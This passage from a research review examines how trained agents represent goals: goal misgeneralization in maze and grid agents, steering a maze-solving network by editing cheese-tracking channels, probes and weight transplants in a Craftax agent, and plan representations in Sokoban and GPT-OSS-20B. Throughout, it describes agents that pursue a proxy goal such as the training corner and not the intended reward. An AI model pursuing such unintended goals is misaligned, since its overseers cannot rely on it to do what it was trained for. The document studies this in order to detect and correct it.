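| Property | Trained on a red cross | Trained on a red diamond, then a red cross |
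|---|---|---|
| Red | −0.19 | 1.15 |
| Cross | 1.63 | 0.28 |
| Diamond | −0.75 | 0.71 |

The values for "red" and "cross" add up to 1.43 in both columns, so both agents are equally good at reaching red crosses. But the agent in the right-hand column already valued red when the second stage began, so the value of a red cross had only half as far to rise and "cross" gained much less. The second stage did little to lower "diamond", so it stayed high. When offered a red ring and a blue cross, the agent trained only on red crosses should take the cross in 58 per cent of runs and the ring in 9 per cent. The other agent should take the ring in 37 per cent and the cross in 20 per cent. In the remaining runs, they should reach neither.

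The full model has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed probabilities match exactly. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. A version that used only the last training stage did clearly worse, at 0.204. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, at 0.153, so order explains little of the overall variation. After being fitted only to agents with one training stage, the model also predicted fairly well how agents with two stages would behave.

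Again leaving out near-ties, the model picked the right object in 87.71 per cent of cases. This fell to 79.03 per cent when Brown and Young discarded the runs in which the agent reached neither object and rescaled the rest. The stricter figure better measures how well the model predicts a choice between two objects.

Brown and Young's data also help show whether agents valued red and cross separately or only in combination. They fitted scores directly to each agent's behaviour instead of predicting the scores from its training. The error was 0.092 when every object had a free score, and 0.125 when an object's score had to be the sum of a colour score and a shape score. Separate scores for colour and shape therefore achieve about 88 per cent of the improvement over guessing that free scores achieve, so most agents probably weren't pursuing "red cross" as an indivisible unit. Combinations may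 still matter a little, since adding terms for them to a simpler version of the model reduced its error from 0.177 to 0.161.

These agents don't fit neatly into the division between category and constraint targets. With both kinds of target, an object either matches or it doesn't, but the agent trained on a red cross often settled for a blue cross and occasionally for a red ring.

### Training environments that separate rival goals

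If training doesn't determine which goal an agent learns because the possible goals are met by the same behaviour in nearly every maze, trainers can add mazes where the goals require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies how many such mazes are needed. It calls a maze *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly in it and still score more than some amount $C$ below the best possible score on the true goal. A maze with cheese in the corner can't distinguish "reach the cheese" from "reach the corner", but most mazes with the cheese elsewhere can.

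Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mix of mazes, but in practice it stops $\varepsilon$ short of the best average. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing mazes in training and $\beta$ their share after deployment, with scores between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training can end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly and falls more than $\beta C$ short after deployment. This agent loses nothing in the other mazes and at most 1 in each distinguishing maze, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If 1 per cent of the mazes are distinguishing and training stops 2 per cent short of the best average, the agent can ignore the cheese completely. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and whether it happens depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

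Their remedy is to train on the mazes where the agent does worst compared with what was achievable. They define the *regret* of an agent $\pi$ in a maze $\theta$ as

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected score. An adversary keeps choosing mazes with high regret, and the agent trains on them. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary will keep choosing those mazes. They prove that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on any mix of the available mazes. The lowest possible worst-case regret is zero here, because some agent could play every maze perfectly.

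The adversary should select for high regret rather than low scores. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that selected for low scores, it mostly produced mazes in which the cheese was walled off, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary mazes.

The guarantee assumes that the adversary can find the distinguishing mazes, that training can include them, and that the reward is correct in them. The researchers tested practical methods in three small grid games. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it was usually on a dish. In the third, agents collected keys to open chests but were rewarded only for the chests, and the wrong goal was to hoard keys. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until distinguishing mazes made up about 10 per cent of the total in the corner and key games, and about 1 per cent in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based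 methods succeeded with 1 per cent.

The best of them used an adversary that could edit mazes and had access to the highest achievable score in each. It worked in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 1 maze in 100,000. But usually nobody knows the highest achievable score, so the adversary has to estimate it from the agent's past attempts. In the key game, these estimates were so misleading that the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training.

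Two of their side experiments bear on how general the learned target was. In one, they moved the cheese through 122 positions in a single maze and tested agents from the corner game. Some agents reached the cheese in part of the maze but missed it in places elsewhere, so their target was broader than the corner but narrower than cheese wherever it is. In the other, they varied how prominently the dish appeared in the agent's input. When the dish filled one grid of numbers, as the cheese did, even ordinary training was somewhat resistant to the wrong goal. Repeating the dish in extra grids made agents much more likely to pursue it, although the reward was the same. This fits Brown and Young's finding that agents learn some properties more readily than others.

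### Different mechanisms behind the same preferences

As with the red cup, behaviour in new environments can't distinguish between internal mechanisms that produce the same choices everywhere. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their definition doesn't require a model to represent a goal.

The agent trained on a red cross goes mainly for crosses and, more weakly, for red things. It might store a score for each property and add up the scores for every object in view. It might instead store one representation of a red cross and head for whatever resembles it most, with shape counting for more than colour. Or it might store no target, and have weights that turn the edges of a cross into movement towards it and do the same more weakly for patches of red. All three would produce consistent preferences, so we can't use those preferences to tell them apart. Brown and Young's equation doesn't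 settle the question either. It gives an object's value as a sum of property scores, but the change in that value during training depends on the object's similarity to the goal, so the same numbers would fit an agent that compares objects with a stored example.

Editing the agent could help narrow this down. We should be able to remove only its interest in red if it stores property scores, but not if it stores a single example.

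## Editing the goal location inside a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) redirected a trained agent by changing a single number inside it. As far as they knew, nobody had pinpointed a goal inside a trained game-playing network before.

The agent is a mouse in a maze, and it gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such agents, the first with the cheese always in the top-right square, the second with it anywhere in the top-right 2 × 2 squares, and so on up to 15 × 15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 5 × 5 agent and tested it with cheese anywhere in the maze. During training, running to the corner brought this agent near the cheese, but it still had to find the cheese to get the reward. Training therefore encouraged it both to head for the corner first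 and to learn where the cheese was.

The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 *convolutional* layers. It has no memory, so it chooses each move using only the current image of the whole maze. A convolutional layer slides the same small sets of weights across the whole image, so it responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears. The layer's output is a stack of grids, called *channels*, and each position in a grid corresponds roughly to a place in the maze.

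### Cheese or corner

When the cheese was outside the training area, the agent sometimes went to it, sometimes ran towards the top-right corner, and occasionally did neither. To find out whether the choice was predictable, Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares and the agent had to choose at a fork between the paths to the cheese and the corner.

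The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The agent was less likely to get the cheese when:

- the cheese was far from the top-right corner in a straight line,
- the walk from the fork to the cheese was long, or
- the cheese was far from the fork in a straight line.

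The distance between cheese and corner mattered most. Leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9 per cent, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. In one maze from the team's earlier post, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't go even two squares out of its way for cheese that is farther from the corner.

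The effect of straight-line distance from the fork is surprising, because only the number of steps would affect an agent that had just learned to collect cheese quickly. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby makes the agent more likely to pursue it, even if a wall is in the way. They are more cautious about this effect than about the effect of the number of steps. When they repeated the analysis on 13 of the 15 agents, straight-line distance from the fork had the expected effect in nine, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

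### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive values moved with it. They found ten more channels like this by eye.

If these 11 channels only pass on the position of the cheese, swapping their activations between two mazes with cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behaviour, even if the walls differ. Mini and colleagues tested this by patching the channels' activations from a run on a second maze into a run on the first, and checking whether the agent's most likely move at the fork changed. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40 per cent of cases when the second maze had its cheese somewhere else, and in 11 per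 cent when the cheese was in the same place.

Judging by the 11 per cent, the channels also seem to carry a little information about other things. The 40 per cent may be no higher because the new position will often lie in the same direction from the fork as the old one, and an agent already heading for the corner may not change its move.

Mini and colleagues also compared these channels with 11 others chosen at random. This time they averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. For the cheese channels, the change was 1.26 per cent with cheese in a random place and 0.88 per cent with cheese in the same place. For the random channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. So the position of the cheese made a difference only in the channels that seemed to track it, and the difference was smaller than the researchers had expected.

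### Moving the target with one activation

To redirect the agent, Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at every step and let the remaining layers choose the move. The agent often walked to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation, even though nothing was there, and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked across a whole maze, they targeted each open square in turn, with the real cheese removed. They then looked at the probability of each move along the shortest path from the start to the target. For a path of $t$ steps, their score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

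$$P_{path} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t},$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent makes the right move $a_i$ from square $s_i$. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone. When they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels, it was 0.695.

These scores are per-step probabilities, not success rates. An agent that makes the right move with probability 0.647 at each of ten steps has about a 1.3 per cent chance of completing the path without a wasted move. With 0.695, the chance is about 2.6 per cent. The chance of eventually arriving is higher in both cases, because an agent that pauses or takes a wrong turn can still recover.

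Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese in ways they didn't find. Editing only the known channels leaves these other mechanisms unchanged, so they may still steer the agent towards any cheese left in the maze.

The 11 channels also differ in their effects. According to the team's post, editing channel 88 had about the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 influenced the agent only in certain parts of the maze. The researchers suspect that each channel feeds a slightly different cheese-seeking computation, active under slightly different conditions.

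### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also steered the mouse with vectors that cover all 32,768 activations in the layer. To get the *cheese vector*, they ran the network on a maze with the mouse at its starting square, ran it again with the cheese removed, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector from the layer's activations at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the damage done by random editing can't explain the result.

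The *top-right vector* comes from two versions of a maze that differ in their walls. In one of them, the researchers opened a passage to the extreme top-right corner. The two vectors have almost opposite patterns of success:

| | Cheese vector | Top-right vector |
|---|---|---|
| What it is the difference between | a maze with cheese and the same maze without | a maze with a passage to the extreme corner and the same maze without |
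| Effect of subtracting it | the agent mostly ignores the cheese | almost none |
| Effect of adding it | almost none | the agent is more likely to go to the corner |
| Use in a different maze | works if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position | often works |

In a follow-up post, Turner, who supervised the project, reports that the method for making a cheese vector also worked on the other agents, except the one whose training cheese never moved, which ignores cheese anyway. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects.

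Turner could not explain why each vector works in only one direction. Grietzer hypothesized that subtracting the cheese vector stops the agent from detecting cheese in one part of the image. Adding the vector would then do nothing because the agent already detects the cheese. A similar explanation may work for the top-right vector if it represents an open passage. Adding it would make the network respond as if the passage were there, while subtracting it in a maze without such a passage would have no effect because there would be nothing to remove. If this is right, both vectors change what the agent perceives rather than how strongly it pursues a goal.

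The blindness hypothesis is only approximately true. In many mazes, an agent with the cheese vector subtracted behaved just like an agent in a maze without cheese, but in a few it behaved differently.

### A kind in the weights, a place in the activations

At the layer that the researchers edited, the network represents where the cheese is. The best evidence is that the cheese vector transfers poorly. If it represented cheese in general, subtracting it should make the agent ignore cheese anywhere, but this works only when the cheese is within about two squares of where it was when the vector was computed. The coarse grid may account for some of this tolerance, since 16 positions cover 25 squares. The patching results also support this interpretation, because the contents of the 11 channels could mostly be swapped between mazes that shared only the position of the cheese.

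In the terms used here, the edited activations represent an instance. But an earlier part of the network has to recognize cheese, which is a kind of thing, before a later layer can represent its position. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked for this recognition step in the first layer of the same network. No single channel responded specifically to cheese. They then treated each position as a point in a space with one dimension per channel and grouped similar points. The groups corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners.

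This shows that the first layer contains enough information to tell cheese from everything else, but the raw pixels also contain it, because the cheese is a single colour in the input image. Channel 55 provides better evidence. It follows the cheese to other parts of the maze, even though the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares during training. The layers before channel 55 must therefore respond to cheese wherever it is, as we would expect from convolutional layers.

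We can therefore distinguish two stages. The first recognizes a kind of object, cheese, and marks its location, and the second seeks that location. The weights of the first stage apply to any piece of cheese, while the activations passed to the second stage represent one location in one maze. The Sokoban network described earlier has a similar division between its weights and its activations.

This also helps show where in the network the goal misgeneralization arises. The agent can ignore cheese whose position is clearly represented halfway through its network, so at least in those cases it fails after recognizing the cheese.

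It's less clear what the first stage recognizes. Mini and colleagues varied where the cheese was, but not what it looked like. The cheese was the only yellow object in the maze, so the network may have learned to mark anything yellow. Langosco and colleagues found a preference for yellow gems, but in a different agent, trained on yellow lines, so their result doesn't settle the matter. An easy test would be to put a yellow gem in the cheese-trained agent's maze and check whether channel 55 marks it.

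The edited activations might not be a pure instance. An activation in channel 55 has a position in the grid, but its channel might also act as a label meaning "cheese", in which case the layer represents "cheese here" rather than just "here". These two possibilities can't be distinguished when the agent seeks only one kind of object. One test would be to train an agent to seek cheese on some runs and gems on others, depending on a signal. If cheese and gems activated different channels, the middle of the network would represent the kind of object as well as its location.

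### Whether the edit changes a goal or a belief

A commenter on the team's post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation, when it might just encode where the agent believes the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief, and the edit would then deceive the agent about where the cheese is without changing what it wants.

The researchers answered that they use "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean whatever part of the computation attracts the agent to a place that tracks the cheese. On this definition, channel 55 is part of the motivation even if all it does is represent a position. They also argued that any motivation, broken down far enough, must consist of simple operations like this that aren't motivations themselves.

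The reader accepted this but still thought the distinction mattered for control. Someone who can edit only an agent's beliefs has to work out which false belief will lead to the desired behaviour. This is easy when the agent is a mouse that walks to wherever the cheese seems to be. It is much harder when the agent is capable and has complicated plans, especially if the desired behaviour is general, such as "pet all the cats in the environment".

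This objection seems right to me as a limit on what the experiment shows about retargeting, whatever we call the channel.

The edit has the effect one would expect from an instance slot. It can send the mouse to another square, but no known activation would make the mouse seek gems, or dead ends, in every maze. To make this network seek gems, an editor would have to change the earlier weights so that gems activate channel 55.

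### Squares that are hard to reach

Channel 55 doesn't seem to simply hold the agent's destination, because the edit works better for some squares than for others. The agent starts at the bottom left, and the edit works best for squares on or near the path from there to the top-right corner. The farther a square is from that path, the lower the score, and in some mazes the edit didn't change the agent's most likely route at all. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers guessed that in the largest mazes the edit would succeed about 50 per cent of the time for the top-left corner and about 14 per cent for the bottom-right.

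Part of the problem is that the edit is incomplete. Changing several channels worked better than changing one, even when the researchers made the single-channel change larger, and real cheese worked better still.

But the agent also often ignores real cheese that is far from the top-right corner. When Mini and colleagues patched in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead. So even an edit that perfectly imitated cheese in a distant square would fail in many mazes, because the later layers would process it the same way as real cheese there.

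The channels may still represent a location, but these failures are evidence against that location already being the agent's destination. It is more like a candidate that the second stage may or may not select. The edit raised the average score at every distance from the path, so a distant candidate has some influence even when the agent does not go there.

### The pull of the corner

When the candidate loses, it usually loses to the top-right corner, which attracts the agent even in mazes without cheese. The agent could have a habit of moving up and right, or it could be heading for the corner itself. In one maze without cheese, Trim and Grayston found that the agent went up with a probability of more than 80 per cent. They then gave it a maze in which it could go up but the way to the corner led left, and it went left with a probability of 96 per cent. This is evidence against a simple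 habit of going up, but it comes from only a couple of mazes.

How the network represents the corner is less clear. In some mazes the unedited agent stops at a dead end short of the corner, so its target may be a rough region. Turner found that a top-right vector from a small maze can send the agent to the middle of a large one. Small mazes fill only part of the image, so their top-right corner may be at the same position in the image as the middle of a large maze. If that is the reason, the vector encodes a position in the image rather than the general idea of a corner.

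By the last convolutional layer, the competition between cheese and corner has become a choice of direction. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) describes channels in this layer that push the agent to go up, right, down or left. When the cheese was in the training area, a high total in the "go right" channel reliably meant that the cheese was to the right. When the cheese was elsewhere and the total was high, the agent at a fork still went right in 98 per cent of cases, but right led to the cheese in only 33 per cent of them and to the corner in the rest.

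The post's author then set the "go up" channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful. The mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of them, up from 40 per cent without the edit. The edit acts on a direction of movement, so it would presumably hurt performance in mazes where the cheese is above the mouse.

The author's self-described wild guess is that the agent first learned to run to the corner and only later learned to go to the cheese, and that training never fully removed the earlier goal. Varying the cheese's position more widely in training helps, but Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept relying on location until the training region was quite large. Even the agent trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 × 15 squares was less likely to go for cheese far from the corner.

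## Probes and weight transplants: agents in which no separate goal was found

The mouse in the maze network had only two possible goals, the cheese and the corner. An agent with many possible goals has more use for a record of the one it is pursuing, and researchers might be able to find that record and change it. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a 2025 write-up of preliminary research, describes an attempt to do this in Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The player has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools, and earns rewards for a long list of achievements. Many achievements depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood.

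The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps. The author chose Craftax because the same skills, such as fighting and navigation, serve many different tasks. This seemed likely to encourage a reasoning process that someone editing the network could aim at different goals.

### Probes for the current goal

The author trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict the next achievement it would complete, the next type of item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The first three are kinds of things and the last is a particular place, so the probes covered both category and instance targets.

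The probes were accurate, but so were comparison probes that received the raw observation instead of the activations. If the agent is standing next to a tree and has no wood, it is easy to guess that it will gather wood next. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals. The write-up concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals.

The probes' accuracy is therefore no evidence of a stored goal, but the comparison is only weak evidence against one. Suppose two agents always chop a tree when they are next to one and have no wood. The first computes and stores the goal "wood" and then acts on it, while the second goes straight from seeing the tree to chopping. A probe would predict the next item equally well from either agent's activations or from the observation. To tell the agents apart, a researcher would need cases in which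 the same observation occurs with different goals.

The Craftax study used only linear probes, which may also have been too simple. Barez and colleagues point out that low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to read it. In the grid experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe identified the contents of 39.1 per cent of squares, while a two-layer probe identified 75.7 per cent from the same activations.

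A network can even rely on activations that probes decode poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count shapes. They ran it on a picture of a square and a rectangle, and again on the same picture without the rectangle. They then copied the middle-layer activations at the square from the first run into the second. The model's count changed from 1 to 2, although the square was in both pictures. Probes decoded the total from those activations with little accuracy.

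The failed steering is separate evidence, but it has a similar weakness, because a probe may rely on different features from the network. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. They split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked them by how closely they matched the probe's vector, then separately by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for up to 27 per cent of statements. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed it for about 6 per cent, and removing random features changed it for 1 per cent. So the Craftax agent might have a usable goal representation that the probes' vectors mostly missed.

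### Moving a goal by moving weights

The author then looked for goals in the weights, using a method from *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023). The method needs a base model with weights $\theta_{pre}$ and a copy with weights $\theta_{ft}$ that has had further training on one task, which is called *fine-tuning*. A list $\gamma$ of zeros and ones determines which weights to transplant from the copy:

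$$\theta_{new} = \gamma \odot \theta_{ft} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{pre},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. If the new model performs almost as well as the copy even though $\gamma$ contains very few ones, those few weights are enough to produce what fine-tuning added.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025), another study of language models, explains how weight transplants differ from activation patching. Patching replaces the information passing through a network, whereas a transplant changes what the network does with that information. In the cup agent, patching could replace a stored "cup" with "bowl". If the agent had no stored "cup" and only a tendency to grasp cups, patching would have nothing to replace, but a transplant could still change the tendency.

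In the Craftax study, the author fine-tuned copies of the agent on 12 new reward schemes, for 50 million steps each. Some schemes rewarded only hunting one kind of creature, such as cows or zombies. Others rewarded only making torches or arrows, gathering one material, or placing stone on water or lava. A penalty kept the weights close to their original values. The author then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent.

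Transplanting 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent, was enough for the original agent to earn as much under the new scheme as the fine-tuned copy. The author also fine-tuned on each scheme five times in different sets of worlds, and many of the same weights were among those that changed most each time. Random selection would have produced almost no overlap. Hunting zombies and hunting skeletons also shared many weights, presumably because both require fighting. When the author transplanted the weights for two goals at once, averaging any that were in both sets, the agent mostly pursued both.

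### Reflexes or a slot

The author interprets these results as "goal-conditioned reflexes". On this reading, each set of weights is tied to one goal, and the networks share no slot where an arbitrary new goal could be written.

A much simpler agent would produce the same pattern of results. Suppose an agent assigns a fixed attraction to each kind of thing and always goes to the most attractive thing in view:

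| | Tree | Coal | Cow | Snail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuned on cows | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuned on snails | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Transplanting a single weight makes the original agent hunt cows, and repeated fine-tuning on cows changes that same weight every time. Transplanting two weights makes it hunt both cows and snails. But the agent has no single place that stores its target, where "cow" could be replaced with "snail". In this report's terms, its targets are categories, because it hunts any cow rather than a particular one, and they are spread over separate weights.

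The result with two goals is some evidence against a shared slot. If both transplants had overwritten the same slot, we might expect them to interfere with each other. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a slot might be able to hold the sum of two goals.

Some of the new tasks seem to require more than reflexes. To make a torch, for example, the agent has to bring wood and coal to a crafting table. A chain of reflexes could manage this if each step leaves the agent in a situation that triggers the next. The original agent also had experience with most of these tasks, because ordinary Craftax rewards the player the first time each one is completed. Fine-tuning may therefore have strengthened existing habits. The author considers this more likely than long-term planning but calls the results inconclusive, because the transplanted weights might instead evaluate how well each action serves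 a goal. No experiment directly tests for planning, so the case for reflexes depends heavily on the failed probes and has the same weaknesses.

The transplanted weights also may not be specific to goals. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30 per cent of the weights in ten language models, even without a penalty on changes. The changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict across random seeds, training data and training algorithms. If something similar happens in Craftax, some of the overlap reflects which weights are easy to change in this agent, whatever the goal. It would help to know whether runs on the same goal overlap more than runs on different goals. The author measured both, but counted weights common to all five runs in one case and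 to pairs of runs in the other, so the figures are hard to compare.

None of this affects the finding that the transplants changed what the agent did. But a practical drawback of retargeting an agent this way is that someone first has to train a copy on the new goal. The author suggests that this may matter less for agents built from language models, which may already have learned almost any goal we would want them to pursue.

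A similar ambiguity arises with quick switching between goals. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes a small agent trained on a 4 × 4 grid with keys of three colours, where the reward alternated between favouring the purple key and favouring the blue one. The agent at first needed more than 15 rounds of training to learn either goal, but later could switch between them in 15. The author guesses that the agent has a separate, replaceable representation of its goal, but had not located it. The agent in the table would also switch quickly, since only two of its numbers would have to change. Editing the agent to collect a yellow key, which neither reward scheme favoured, would be a better test, and the author plans to try it. If replacing "blue" with "yellow" in one place were enough, that would be good evidence of a slot.

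Some agents have a slot for a goal by design, because they receive the goal as part of their input. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies agents of this kind that head for places whose internal representation resembles the goal's. The researchers gave one patch of a four-room map the same representation as the goal. The agent often made a detour through the patch, even on runs where it later reached the real goal. Its target is therefore close to a constraint, "represented like the goal", which the wrong place can also satisfy. The Craftax agent's input never specified a goal, and its list of rewarded achievements never changed, so training was less likely to produce a slot.

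### A detailed plan with a fixed objective

Steering with probe vectors can work well when an agent does store the information the probes are trained to detect. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. For each square, one probe was trained to predict whether the agent would step onto it later and from which direction, and another to predict whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. These probes predicted far better than probes trained on the raw observation. It usually isn't obvious from a Sokoban board where a box will go ten moves later, so the network must have computed some of this itself.

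They then built levels with a short and a long route, and added probe vectors to make the network represent the long route as the one to take and the short one as unused. When they edited the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases when the routes were for the agent itself, and in 80.6 per cent when they were for a box. With vectors from untrained probes, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

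These edits changed the agent's planned route but not its goal, which was still to get the boxes onto the marked squares.

Taufeeque and colleagues read the plan directly from the activations of a network of the same design. Of its 96 grids of activations, 59 hold parts of planned paths. Erasing what these grids carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Some grids cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later moves. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a grid for later moves holds the second push until the agent has made the first.

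The network builds these paths from both ends, as described earlier, and several further mechanisms turn them into a plan:

1. The weights that extend a path straight ahead are larger than the weights that turn it, so a path normally continues straight until something blocks it.
2. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this in a level with two equally good paths, both paths stayed active.
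3. The plan for the boxes passes to the grids for the agent's own movements, shifted by a square because the agent has to stand behind the box it is pushing.
4. Other grids pick out the next move from this plan.

None of these steps requires an activation that means "put the boxes on the marked squares". That was the objective in every training level, so training could build it into the weights, and only the layout of each level had to be in the activations. A probe is trained to tell cases apart, so it can't be trained to detect an objective that is the same in every case. Even perfect probes could therefore recover the whole plan without finding the objective.

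The network's preference for short routes is an example of an objective that isn't stored as a separate quantity. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training, and it usually takes the shorter route. But Taufeeque and colleagues found nothing in the path activations that measures a route's length. Paths grow at a limited speed, so a short one usually connects a box to its goal first and then suppresses the others. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn paths, one of length 13 and one of length 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer path. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. Someone trying to make the agent prefer long routes would therefore have no stored preference to reverse, and would have to change how the search runs.

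In an early talk on the Sokoban project, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) hypothesized that the network contained candidate plans along with evaluations of how well they served its objective, and hoped that probes could detect both. However, in the later analysis by Taufeeque and colleagues, which he co-authored, the same activations serve as both plans and evaluations. A high value in a path grid means that the network plans a move, and it also works like a judgement that the move is good, because values spread back from marked squares and obstacles. The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function. If they are right, the network evaluates its plans internally, but the evaluations can't easily be separated from the plans.

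Taufeeque and colleagues also found that reading the grids directly worked better than using probes. Editing the grids for the agent's movements changed its next move in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for edits based on probes. They attribute the difference to the probes' reliance on some grids that merely correlate with the plan.

### A goal square that the prompt specifies

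GPT-OSS-20B differs from the game-playing agents because it reads its goal in the prompt. A model had to extract the goal's position from the text to do well in the grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues, so GPT-OSS-20B is a better candidate than those agents for having a goal in its activations.

Before the model reasoned about its move, the two-layer probe correctly identified the goal square in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on grid size, and the agent's own square in 72 to 100 per cent. But it often gave neighbouring squares the same labels, so it recovered something more like a blurred region than an exact position. After the reasoning, the probe missed both squares more often and produced more false alarms. But the average error of a probe for distance to the goal fell from 3.2 to 2.7 steps, although another measure of its fit got slightly worse. At the points probed, the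 representation of the target is close to an instance, a rough location on one map, and it fades as the model chooses a move.

Arghal and colleagues also found that, on average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map that the probe recovered. They take this as a sign that the model was often pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because on an open grid up to half of all possible moves bring the agent closer to any given square, so a wrong move will often be right for a slightly different map by chance. Overall, more of the model's moves were also right on the real grid (about 87 per cent) than on the recovered map (82.5 per cent).

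The probes also don't show that the model uses the location information at the place where they found it. Patching worked only when applied to all layers at once. The 456 single-layer patches failed, even at the part of the prompt that described the grid. This may be because layers before the patched one had already passed the original position to other parts of the text. The researchers tried only three layers individually, so another might have worked.

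Other networks also contain information that they do not use. In the last layers of Huang and Chang's counting model, probes could read the total from the activations at each shape with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing those activations with different ones had no effect. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that when a language model chose the wrong value from a set of about 50, a probe on its last layer could still recover the right one 73.9 per cent of the time.

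### The pull of a useless key

Arghal and colleagues learned more about the model's goals by adding a key to the grid. In one version, the agent needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal. In another, they removed the door, so the key had no use. In a third, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it.

| | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
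| Key needed for a door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Useless key on one of two paths | 71.4% | 67.3% |

In the grid without a door, 75 per cent of the model's non-optimal moves went towards the key. But about 97 per cent of all moves were optimal, so the key was a weak influence rather than a rival goal. In the third grid, the model reached the goal in 75.5 per cent of runs without a key and slightly less often with one.

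The researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always suppress this association. If so, the model has a weak target, the category of keys, in addition to the location given in the prompt. The association would have to apply to keys in general, because nothing would have led the model to value this particular key.

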